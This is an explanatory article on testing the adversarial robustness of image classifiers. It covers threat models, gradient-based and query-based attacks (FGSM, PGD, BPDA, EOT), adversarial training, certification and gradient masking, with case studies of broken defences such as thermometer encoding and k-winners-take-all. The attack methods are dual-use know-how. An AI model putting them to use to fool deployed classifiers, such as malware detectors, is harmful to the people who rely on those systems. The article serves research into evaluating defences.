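# Testing the adversarial robustness of new neural-network layers and architectures

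## What a robustness claim says and how attacks test it

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sums. These networks label ordinary pictures accurately, but Christian Szegedy and co-workers reported in 2013 that someone who knows the network can usually make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Slightly altered sound recordings can fool speech recognisers in the same way.

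Some researchers have tried to redesign networks to resist adversarial examples. They add a layer that cleans up the input, replace the usual activation function (the simple function at the end of each layer) with an unusual one, or use a different architecture, and then report that known attacks no longer work. Many of these networks were not robust. The known attacks did fail, but adversarial examples still existed, and a better attack soon found them.

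Most of the test images come from three public datasets. MNIST has small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The threat model

A claim that a network resists adversarial examples means little without a threat model, which defines the examples the claim covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide by researchers at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, says a threat model should cover the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or can be refuted by anyone who makes a very large change to the input.

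An untargeted attacker wants the model to give any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as "benign" for a piece of malware. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that designers of defences usually test against untargeted attacks, since a model that withstands these also withstands targeted ones. People trying to break a defence often use targeted attacks instead, because a targeted success is more impressive.

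An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the full design and all the weights, to black-box access, which includes only the model's outputs or not even those. Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every input. A fixed secret vector added to the network's output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

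Capability means how far the attacker may alter the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three common measures. L0 counts the altered pixels. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, treated as long lists of numbers. L∞ is the largest change to any single number, with no limit on how many numbers change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed in the chosen measure. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ change of 8/255, or about 0.031, on pixel values from 0 to 1, which is 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. No robustness is possible at an L∞ budget of 0.5, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, nonetheless found an earlier paper that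 reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

These measures are rough stand-ins for "looks the same to a person", and real attackers need not stay within limits based on them. Carlini and colleagues defend them by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a realistic one, although a model that passes may still fail under a realistic one. An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claimed limit. If a designer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example that needs a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

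With an L∞ budget, the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. For an input x with correct label y, find the change δ that will

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input number i.

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the attack.

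### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why a change too small to see can be enough. It computes a score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and picks one of two classes by the sign of s. Changing the inputs by δ moves the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker who may move each input by at most ε does best to move every one of them by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

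ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score can move by about 0.96, although the average input contributes only 0.0003 of that. The budget per input stays the same as pictures get larger, while the total effect grows with n.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If the direction of each change is chosen independently at random, most of the contributions cancel. Assuming the weights are equal in size, the typical movement is about ε times m times the square root of n, or 0.017 in this example. A model that withstands random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker.

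Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model erred on 1.6% of clean images and on 99% of images altered by the most damaging change possible at ε = 0.25. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's response bends considerably more often along a straight path from an input towards an adversarial example than along a random path, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the input. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models but at best a first approximation for deep networks.

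### Attacks that follow the gradient

In a deep network the attacker has no single list of weights to read off. The gradient of the loss takes its place: a list which gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Software computes it by backpropagation, the backward pass through the layers that training also uses. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

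x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

For a linear two-class model this is the optimal attack. For a deep network it relies on the gradient at x still pointing uphill a distance ε away, and often it does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input number by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
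4. Put back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where Π stands for the correction in step 4.

A search of this kind can end on a local peak of the loss, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. The usual remedy is random restarts, in which the attacker runs PGD from several starting points and counts a success if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height. They concluded that PGD comes close to the best any attack can do with gradients alone. Restarts still lowered accuracy slightly on their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, from 93.2% with one run of 40 steps to 90.4% with 20 such runs. With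 20 runs of 100 steps, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

The choice of loss matters too. A classifier computes a raw score z(k), called a logit, for each class k, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities p(k) by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The standard loss in training is cross-entropy, −log p(y). Its gradient with respect to the input is

−(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(k) ∇z(k), summed over the wrong classes k.

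When p(y) is close to 1, every other p(k) is close to 0 and the whole expression approaches zero. If the correct logit exceeds all the others by 110, the wrong classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸ or less, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to move in. Dividing all the logits by ten restores the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Rescaling the logits was enough to make PGD effective again.

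A margin loss avoids the exponentials. It is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one,

max z(k) − z(y), taken over the wrong classes k,

and it is positive exactly when the model errs. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks around a loss of this type, and many authors call it the CW loss after them. Their L2 attack also poses the problem differently. As the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes it out, the attacker has no fixed budget and minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant times the margin term, so the output is the smallest change that works. Neither loss wins everywhere. Croce and Hein ran several versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, and the version that most often did best left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

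### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who cannot use the gradient can query the model. If the model returns its class scores, the attacker can estimate one entry of the gradient by nudging one input number up and then down and seeing how the loss changes. Doing this for every number in a CIFAR-10 picture takes 6,144 queries per step, so practical methods nudge many numbers at once in random patterns. Other methods don't estimate the gradient. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. If the model returns only a label, the Boundary Attack moves along the border between right and wrong answers, looking for the point nearest to the original picture. Carlini and colleagues warn that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries for one picture.

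A transfer attack searches for adversarial examples without querying the target. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. The attacker therefore trains a substitute model, runs PGD on it and submits the results to the target. For a network with a new layer, the obvious substitute is the same network without the layer. Gradients flow through it normally, so the search is unaffected by anything in the new layer that interferes with PGD.

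### Adversarial training as the baseline

Adversarial training, the most durable defence, leaves the architecture unchanged. The designer attacks the network throughout training and trains it to classify the resulting examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a nested optimisation problem: choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, replaces the originals with the altered images and updates the weights as usual.

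Adversarial training needs a strong attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or higher. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learn to recognise those images and have no resistance to PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% when trained against seven-step PGD, a typical drop. The results under attack, at a budget of 8/255, were as follows:

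| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| Margin loss, 30 steps, white-box | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

All seven figures describe the same network, so an author who tried only the transfer attack in the last row could have reported that it was nearly invulnerable. Attack success rates also depend on which inputs the author counts. Under twenty-step PGD, the network misclassifies 54.2% of all test images, but the attack causes errors on only 47.5% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly.

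Later attacks have lowered such figures without overturning them. In 2020 Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from the same group with AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, and measured 44.0% instead of the reported 47.0%. They also found that the most robust models in their comparison all used some variant of adversarial training. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes one such variant, by Tramèr and Boneh, as performing poorly but still being one of the few defences to keep any advantage against attackers who know the design. A fair test of a new layer is therefore whether it adds any robustness to adversarial training of the same network. Tramèr and colleagues examined several defences whose designers had combined them with adversarial training, and found that many of the combinations were less robust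 than adversarial training alone.

### Upper bounds and certificates

When PGD fails on a picture, either the picture has no adversarial example within the budget or PGD missed one. PGD's failure doesn't show which is the case, and robust accuracy under PGD counts both as successes for the defence. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack, and a stronger attack can lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer must show that no attack can work.

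Using several attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester counts only the pictures that survive every attack. If two attacks each leave 50 of 100 pictures correctly labelled, anywhere from 0 to 50 pictures may survive both. That count gives the combined bound, and it can't be worked out from the two separate results.

A certificate bounds the figure from below by proving that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input. For the linear classifier above, such a change can move the score by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so a score larger than this in absolute value cannot change sign. The absolute values of the weights in that example sum to 30.72, so no L∞ change of less than about 10/255 can alter the answer for a picture with a score of 1.2.

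Deep networks are much harder to certify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide the methods into exact ones, which always determine whether an adversarial example exists, and conservative ones, which may decline to answer even when none does. No exact method had then scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Their own method certifies a modified classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times over and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class comes up with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then no change with an L2 size below

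R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result, where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Since the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

The certified budgets are small. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. By comparison, changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12. The smoothing method also makes no use of the network's architecture, because it computes the certificate from the network's outputs alone. For these reasons, most designers of new layers offer no certificate and base their claims on failed attacks.

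When a model has both a certified lower bound and an upper bound from attacks, its true robust accuracy can be known to within a small range. An MNIST model that Zhang and co-workers trained for certification has a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so stronger attacks at the same budget could succeed on at most 64 more of the 10,000 test images.

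### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Attacks most often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients fail to guide the attack even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. An early case is defensive distillation, a method for hardening networks. Its designers trained one network, used its output probabilities as labels for a second, and reported that the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the drop to the logits, which distillation made so large that the attacks failed. They left the defended network unchanged but modified the attack, scaling down the logits and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

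New layers are prone to gradient masking. FGSM and PGD work because ordinary layers respond smoothly enough for a gradient at one point to predict the loss a short step away. Designers chose those layers for that property, since training also follows gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the near-linear behaviour that makes a network easy to train also exposes it to attack. A designer who wants resistance will therefore try something less linear. A layer that rounds its input, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and one that adds random numbers gives a different gradient each time. Either may stop PGD while leaving every adversarial example in place, so a lower success rate for PGD is not enough to distinguish masking from real robustness.

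To measure how often this had happened, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the designers had stated. Their tools included BPDA, which computes gradients by replacing a non-differentiable layer with a smooth approximation, and EOT, which averages gradients over a model's random choices. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two other defences, and the attacks did not refute its claims.

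An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of a particular defence and aimed at its weak points. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. But when the same team chose thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which came with adaptive tests, and attacked them, it substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an older defence, without considering what the new one required.

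### The 2019 guide to good practice

The guide by Carlini and colleagues collects what attackers had learned by February 2019, and it is still useful for judging a robustness test. Its main requirement is that designers who have finished a defence should try as hard as they can to break it, starting by asking why it might stop existing attacks from working. Running published attacks at their default settings does not meet this requirement, because other people tuned those settings on other defences.

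The guide also advises testers to run the attack through the whole defended model, with a loss that suits it, and never to use FGSM as the only attack. Testers should double the number of steps and check that the success rate does not change. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a defence that holds only at low step counts offers little protection. Testers should add an attack that uses only class scores, another that uses only labels, and a transfer attack from a similar model, ideally including the undefended original. They should also remove the new component and confirm that the attack then succeeds. If it cannot beat the undefended network, its failure against the defended one is not evidence of robustness. The guide lists sanity checks for masked gradients and calls for clean accuracy, accuracy across a range of budgets, full attack settings, code and trained weights.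 It includes code because the team that examined the ICLR defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues call the checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one. They also expected the common mistakes to change.

Two groups reported within about a year that the guide had not solved the problem, but they drew different lessons. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow it could end up with poor tests. They blamed the number of settings each tester had to choose, and proposed AutoAttack, which has no settings to choose, as the minimum test for any new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences they tested, though they needed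 no new techniques. From one defence to the next, they mostly changed the loss, the component they targeted and the search method.

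## Discontinuous layers: thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all

In the seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on masked gradients, the masking resulted from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues called such gradients obfuscated and identified three types.

A gradient is shattered when it is missing or wrong. A layer that rounds its input shatters the gradient. Numerical instability can also do this, as can a smooth layer whose slope at one point poorly predicts the loss further away.

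A stochastic gradient comes from a model that makes random choices each time it runs, so the gradient from one run is for a different network than the one in the next run.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the rounds. Over 100 rounds, a slope of 0.9 per round gives a product of about 0.00003, and a slope of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000.

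The table gives each defence's accuracy under the team's attacks, without adversarial training. A generative model (last two rows) is a network trained to produce pictures.

| Defence | How it works | Gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% (CIFAR-10) |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% (ImageNet) |
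| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% (CIFAR-10) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% (CIFAR-10) |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% (ImageNet) |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards one that a generative model rates as more probable | Vanishing or exploding | 9% (CIFAR-10) |
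| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar one from a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 55% (MNIST) |

### Replacing a layer on the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gives the attacker a usable gradient when a layer has shattered the real one. Each step of the attack works like this:

1. Run the input forwards through the real network, including the troublesome layer, and compute the loss.
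2. Backpropagate from the loss to the output of that layer as usual.
3. To get past the layer, use the derivative of a smooth stand-in that gives similar outputs.
4. Backpropagate through the remaining layers to the input and take an ordinary PGD step.

Many defences clean up the picture and return something close to the original. For these, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so has a derivative of 1.

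For example, a network might have a layer that rounds each of two inputs to one decimal place, then compute the score 2x₁ − x₂ from the rounded values. It picks one class if the score is negative and the other if it is positive. At (0.32, 0.71) the layer outputs (0.3, 0.7), so the score is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Moving either input by 0.01 doesn't change the rounded values, so the true gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the input.

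If the backward pass treats rounding as the identity, the gradient is (2, −1), so the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂. With ε = 0.05, one full step reaches (0.37, 0.66), which rounds to (0.4, 0.7). The score becomes 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1, and the label flips. Lowering x₂ had no effect, because 0.66 still rounds to 0.7, so the attack worked even though the approximate gradient was wrong for x₂ at this distance. Steps of 0.01 would also have worked, although the first two would have left the score at −0.1.

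Athalye and colleagues found that the stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. When they also used it on the forward pass, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. Using it in both directions means searching for adversarial examples in a different network. BPDA also often needs more steps than plain PGD because each approximate gradient is slightly inaccurate.

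The identity function was a good enough substitute for attacking JPEG compression and a layer that reduces the number of brightness levels. Layers whose output looks nothing like their input, such as layers of spiking neurons that either fire or do not, need a different substitute.

### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. The attacker looks for a picture that raises the loss on average over the model's random choices r. If the loss is smooth for each fixed choice, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

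∇E[L(x, r)] = E[∇L(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(x, rᵢ).

At every PGD step, the attacker runs the model n times on the same picture with new random numbers each time, averages the n gradients, and moves the picture in the direction given by the sign of the average.

Suppose the gradient for some pixel is +3 in half the runs and −1 in the other half. Brightening the pixel raises the loss on average, but an attacker who relies on a single run will darken it half the time. Averaging ten runs per step gives the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

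Ten runs per step were also enough to break stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only with a single gradient step. Random resizing kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' own attack, which averaged over a small, fixed set of resizings. The designers dismissed averaging over more as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as adversarial only if the model misclassified it in all ten runs. The team combined EOT with BPDA for input transformations that are both random and non-differentiable.

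An attacker can get around vanishing and exploding gradients without averaging, by not differentiating through the long chain of computations. The team used BPDA to do this for PixelDefend, whose designers had reported 46% accuracy. For Defense-GAN, the team first searched only among pictures that the generative model can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. They found adversarial examples there, so the defence fails in principle. But the real defence uses an imperfect search to find its replacement picture, and this changed the examples enough that they no longer worked. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of inputs, so the team counted Defense-GAN as only partly broken.

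### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding is meant to break the near-linearity of neural networks at the input. Ian Goodfellow, one of its designers, had blamed adversarial examples on that near-linearity. With l levels, the encoding turns a pixel value x between 0 and 1 into a row of l digits, where the k-th digit is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

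The values 0.61 and 0.69 have the same code, so many small changes to a pixel have no effect. But if a pixel is just below a threshold, a tiny increase flips a digit. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, the attacker can flip a digit in somewhat more than half of the pixels if their values are evenly spread.

Buckman, Roy and colleagues reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that their method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. On MNIST, accuracy rose only from 93.20% to 94.30%. They could not run PGD directly on rows of ones and zeros, so they built their own attack for such inputs and used seven steps of it for adversarial training. The 79.16% is the result of combining the encoding with this training, since the encoding alone had about 50% accuracy under the same attack.

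To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit on the backward pass with a ramp,

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which is zero until the pixel value passes the threshold and then rises with it. Rounding the ramp up to a whole number gives back the original digit. (The paper says to round down, but that would turn every digit into a zero.) The forward pass still used the real encoding.

This attack reduced the accuracy of the network with the encoding but no adversarial training from 50% to 0% at ε = 0.031, and to 1% at half that budget. An ordinary network does no worse. With adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had therefore made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training with an attack that was too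 weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

Buckman and colleagues' own tests suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. It left accuracy at 80% despite having full access to their network, while adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%.

### k-winners-take-all

A single discontinuous layer at the input is fairly easy to get around, because the attacker needs only one stand-in. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, knew of BPDA and proposed to make the activation function throughout the network discontinuous. Most networks use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes on the rest. k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) passes on the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

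φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

The designers choose a sparsity ratio γ and set k to that share of the layer's outputs. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 10,000 outputs keeps 1,000 of them.

Suppose a small layer computes the values 0.9, −0.2, 0.50 and 0.51, and k is 2. It passes on 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.51. If a slight change to the picture raises the third value to 0.52, the layer passes on 0.9, 0, 0.52 and 0 instead. A neuron in the next layer with weights 1, 1, −3 and 2 then drops from 0.9 + 2 × 0.51 = 1.92 to 0.9 − 3 × 0.52 = −0.66. With ReLU, it would have dropped only from 0.42 to 0.36. The gradient at the original picture does not reflect the larger drop, because k-WTA had switched the third value off, making the gradient with respect to it zero.

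Xiao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the weights, such switches become denser as layers get wider, so that even a small change to a picture almost always crosses one. This makes the gradient of little use to an attacker. They argued that training still works because each update to the weights switches few neurons and the training loss adds up over many pictures. They knew of no smooth substitute that would make BPDA possible, and they expected that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer until the attack failed.

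Their tests on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031 and with γ = 0.1, gave these results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% |

The last column gives each network's lowest result across the five attacks. The share of pictures classified correctly under all five could be even lower.

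Tramèr and colleagues saw several weaknesses in these tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without random restarts, and two of the five minimised the L2 size of the change although the claim concerned L∞. Xiao and colleagues also checked that black-box attacks did no better than white-box ones, but the only black-box attacks they tried were transfer attacks. The success of these attacks depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target, and two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if training started from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so such attacks can seldom refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

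The team first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved an image in a random direction, changing the pixels by at most 0.1% of their range, and plotted the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one along the way. The gap stayed nearly constant between sudden jumps. The gradient correctly described the local slope between jumps, but most of the change in the loss happened at the jumps.

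An attacker can get a better direction by comparing points that are further apart. In the rounding example, moving x₁ up and down by 0.05 gives 0.37 and 0.27, which round to 0.4 and 0.3. The score changes by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, a slope of 2. The same comparison for x₂ gives a slope of −1. BPDA found the same slopes, but this method doesn't need a stand-in for the layer.

For k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues made such comparisons in all directions at once. At every step they drew random changes δ with a standard deviation of 8/255 and evaluated the network at x + δ and x − δ, for a total of 20,000 nearby points. The usual way to turn such pairs into a direction is to average

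[L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)] · δ,

which favours the changes that raised the loss. The paper's text describes finite differences of this kind, although its printed formula averages the gradients at the nearby points. For a smooth loss, both approaches estimate the same direction. With rounding, the gradient is zero at almost every point, so averaging gradients would give the attacker nothing.

After 100 steps of this attack, the k-WTA network with ordinary training had 0% accuracy. The adversarially trained network had 0.16%, while the team reports its claimed accuracy as 50.0%. As with thermometer encoding, the new component had made adversarial training worse, because the attack used in training had failed to find the examples that the network needed to learn from. The team's attack needs about two million evaluations per image, but the robustness claim set no limit on the attacker's computing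 time. The team smoothed the loss of the whole network, so the attack did not need the stand-in for each layer that BPDA lacked.

### Warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

1. **One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.** PGD can do everything that FGSM can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker has strictly more information and should do at least as well.
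3. **Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some inputs.** Every classifier errs if the attacker may replace the picture entirely.
4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** The team suggests trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. **A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.** Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a large one.

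All five signs concern how well attacks do, so a reader can often check for them in a published table. The 67% and 80% for thermometer encoding are an example of the second sign. An ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues examined showed the third. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, where no robustness is possible. A better attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031.

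The absence of the signs is much weaker evidence. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case of masking, but designers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during adversarial training how much to add. The method's designers had reported none of the five signs.

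Popovic and colleagues trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged 25 gradients per step using EOT, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, more than six points below that of the network without noise. In all 16 combinations of noise type, architecture and budget they tested, the noise raised accuracy against plain PGD but lowered it against PGD with EOT.

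The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' paper for the finding that none of the five signs was present, and did not repeat the full check on their own networks. Their figures do show that the first sign was absent, since the noisy network's accuracy was 71.24% under FGSM and 60.60% under PGD. A defence like this could show none of the signs because the noise weakened PGD without stopping it, and a weakened attack can still improve with more steps and larger budgets.

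Designers still rely on the signs of obfuscation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues against obfuscation on the grounds that attacks grow stronger with more steps. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which tests an object detector, makes a similar argument from the failure of transfer attacks, but leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work. Xiao and colleagues had made the same argument for k-WTA.

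*DRIFT* (2025) uses BPDA and EOT, and also compares the computed gradient with the slope measured by nudging the picture in random directions. The two agree closely. But the longest nudge has an L2 size of 0.01, which changes a typical pixel value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by about 0.00003, less than a thousandth of the usual budget of 8/255. Agreement at that distance shows that the gradient is locally correct, but a k-WTA gradient is also locally correct between jumps and could well pass the same check.

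### Compression that resists approximate gradients

BPDA does not break every defence that processes the input. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on several learned compressors placed in front of a standard ImageNet classifier. These defences compress and reconstruct each picture before classification, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes.

One compressor, Hyperprior, clearly masked its gradients. At a budget of 4/255, white-box PGD left 78.84% accuracy, about the same as with no attack. BPDA, with the identity function replacing the compressor on the backward pass, left 10.94%. Replacing the compressor there with a second network trained to imitate it lowered accuracy to 0.98%. In another test, substituting random numbers for Hyperprior's gradient did not weaken PGD, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attacker than noise.

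Compressors trained for realism behaved differently. They fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so that the reconstruction resembles a natural photograph. One of them, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, so the team could compare two settings of the same network. At high realism, the classifier had 61.72% clean accuracy. Ten-step white-box PGD, which uses the true gradient, reduced accuracy to 35.88% and was more effective than the two BPDA attacks, which left 56.36% and 47.62%. The strongest ten-step attack used gradients from other realism settings and reduced accuracy to 34.50%.

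Ten steps are few, however. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, with the budget still at 4/255, longer runs of white-box PGD did much better:

| PGD steps | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism remained an advantage throughout, but after 400 steps less than a third of the clean accuracy was left. At 8/255, only 6.46% remained. High realism did not always ensure robustness even with ten steps, since HiFiC, the high-realism counterpart of Hyperprior, fell to 11.83% at 4/255.

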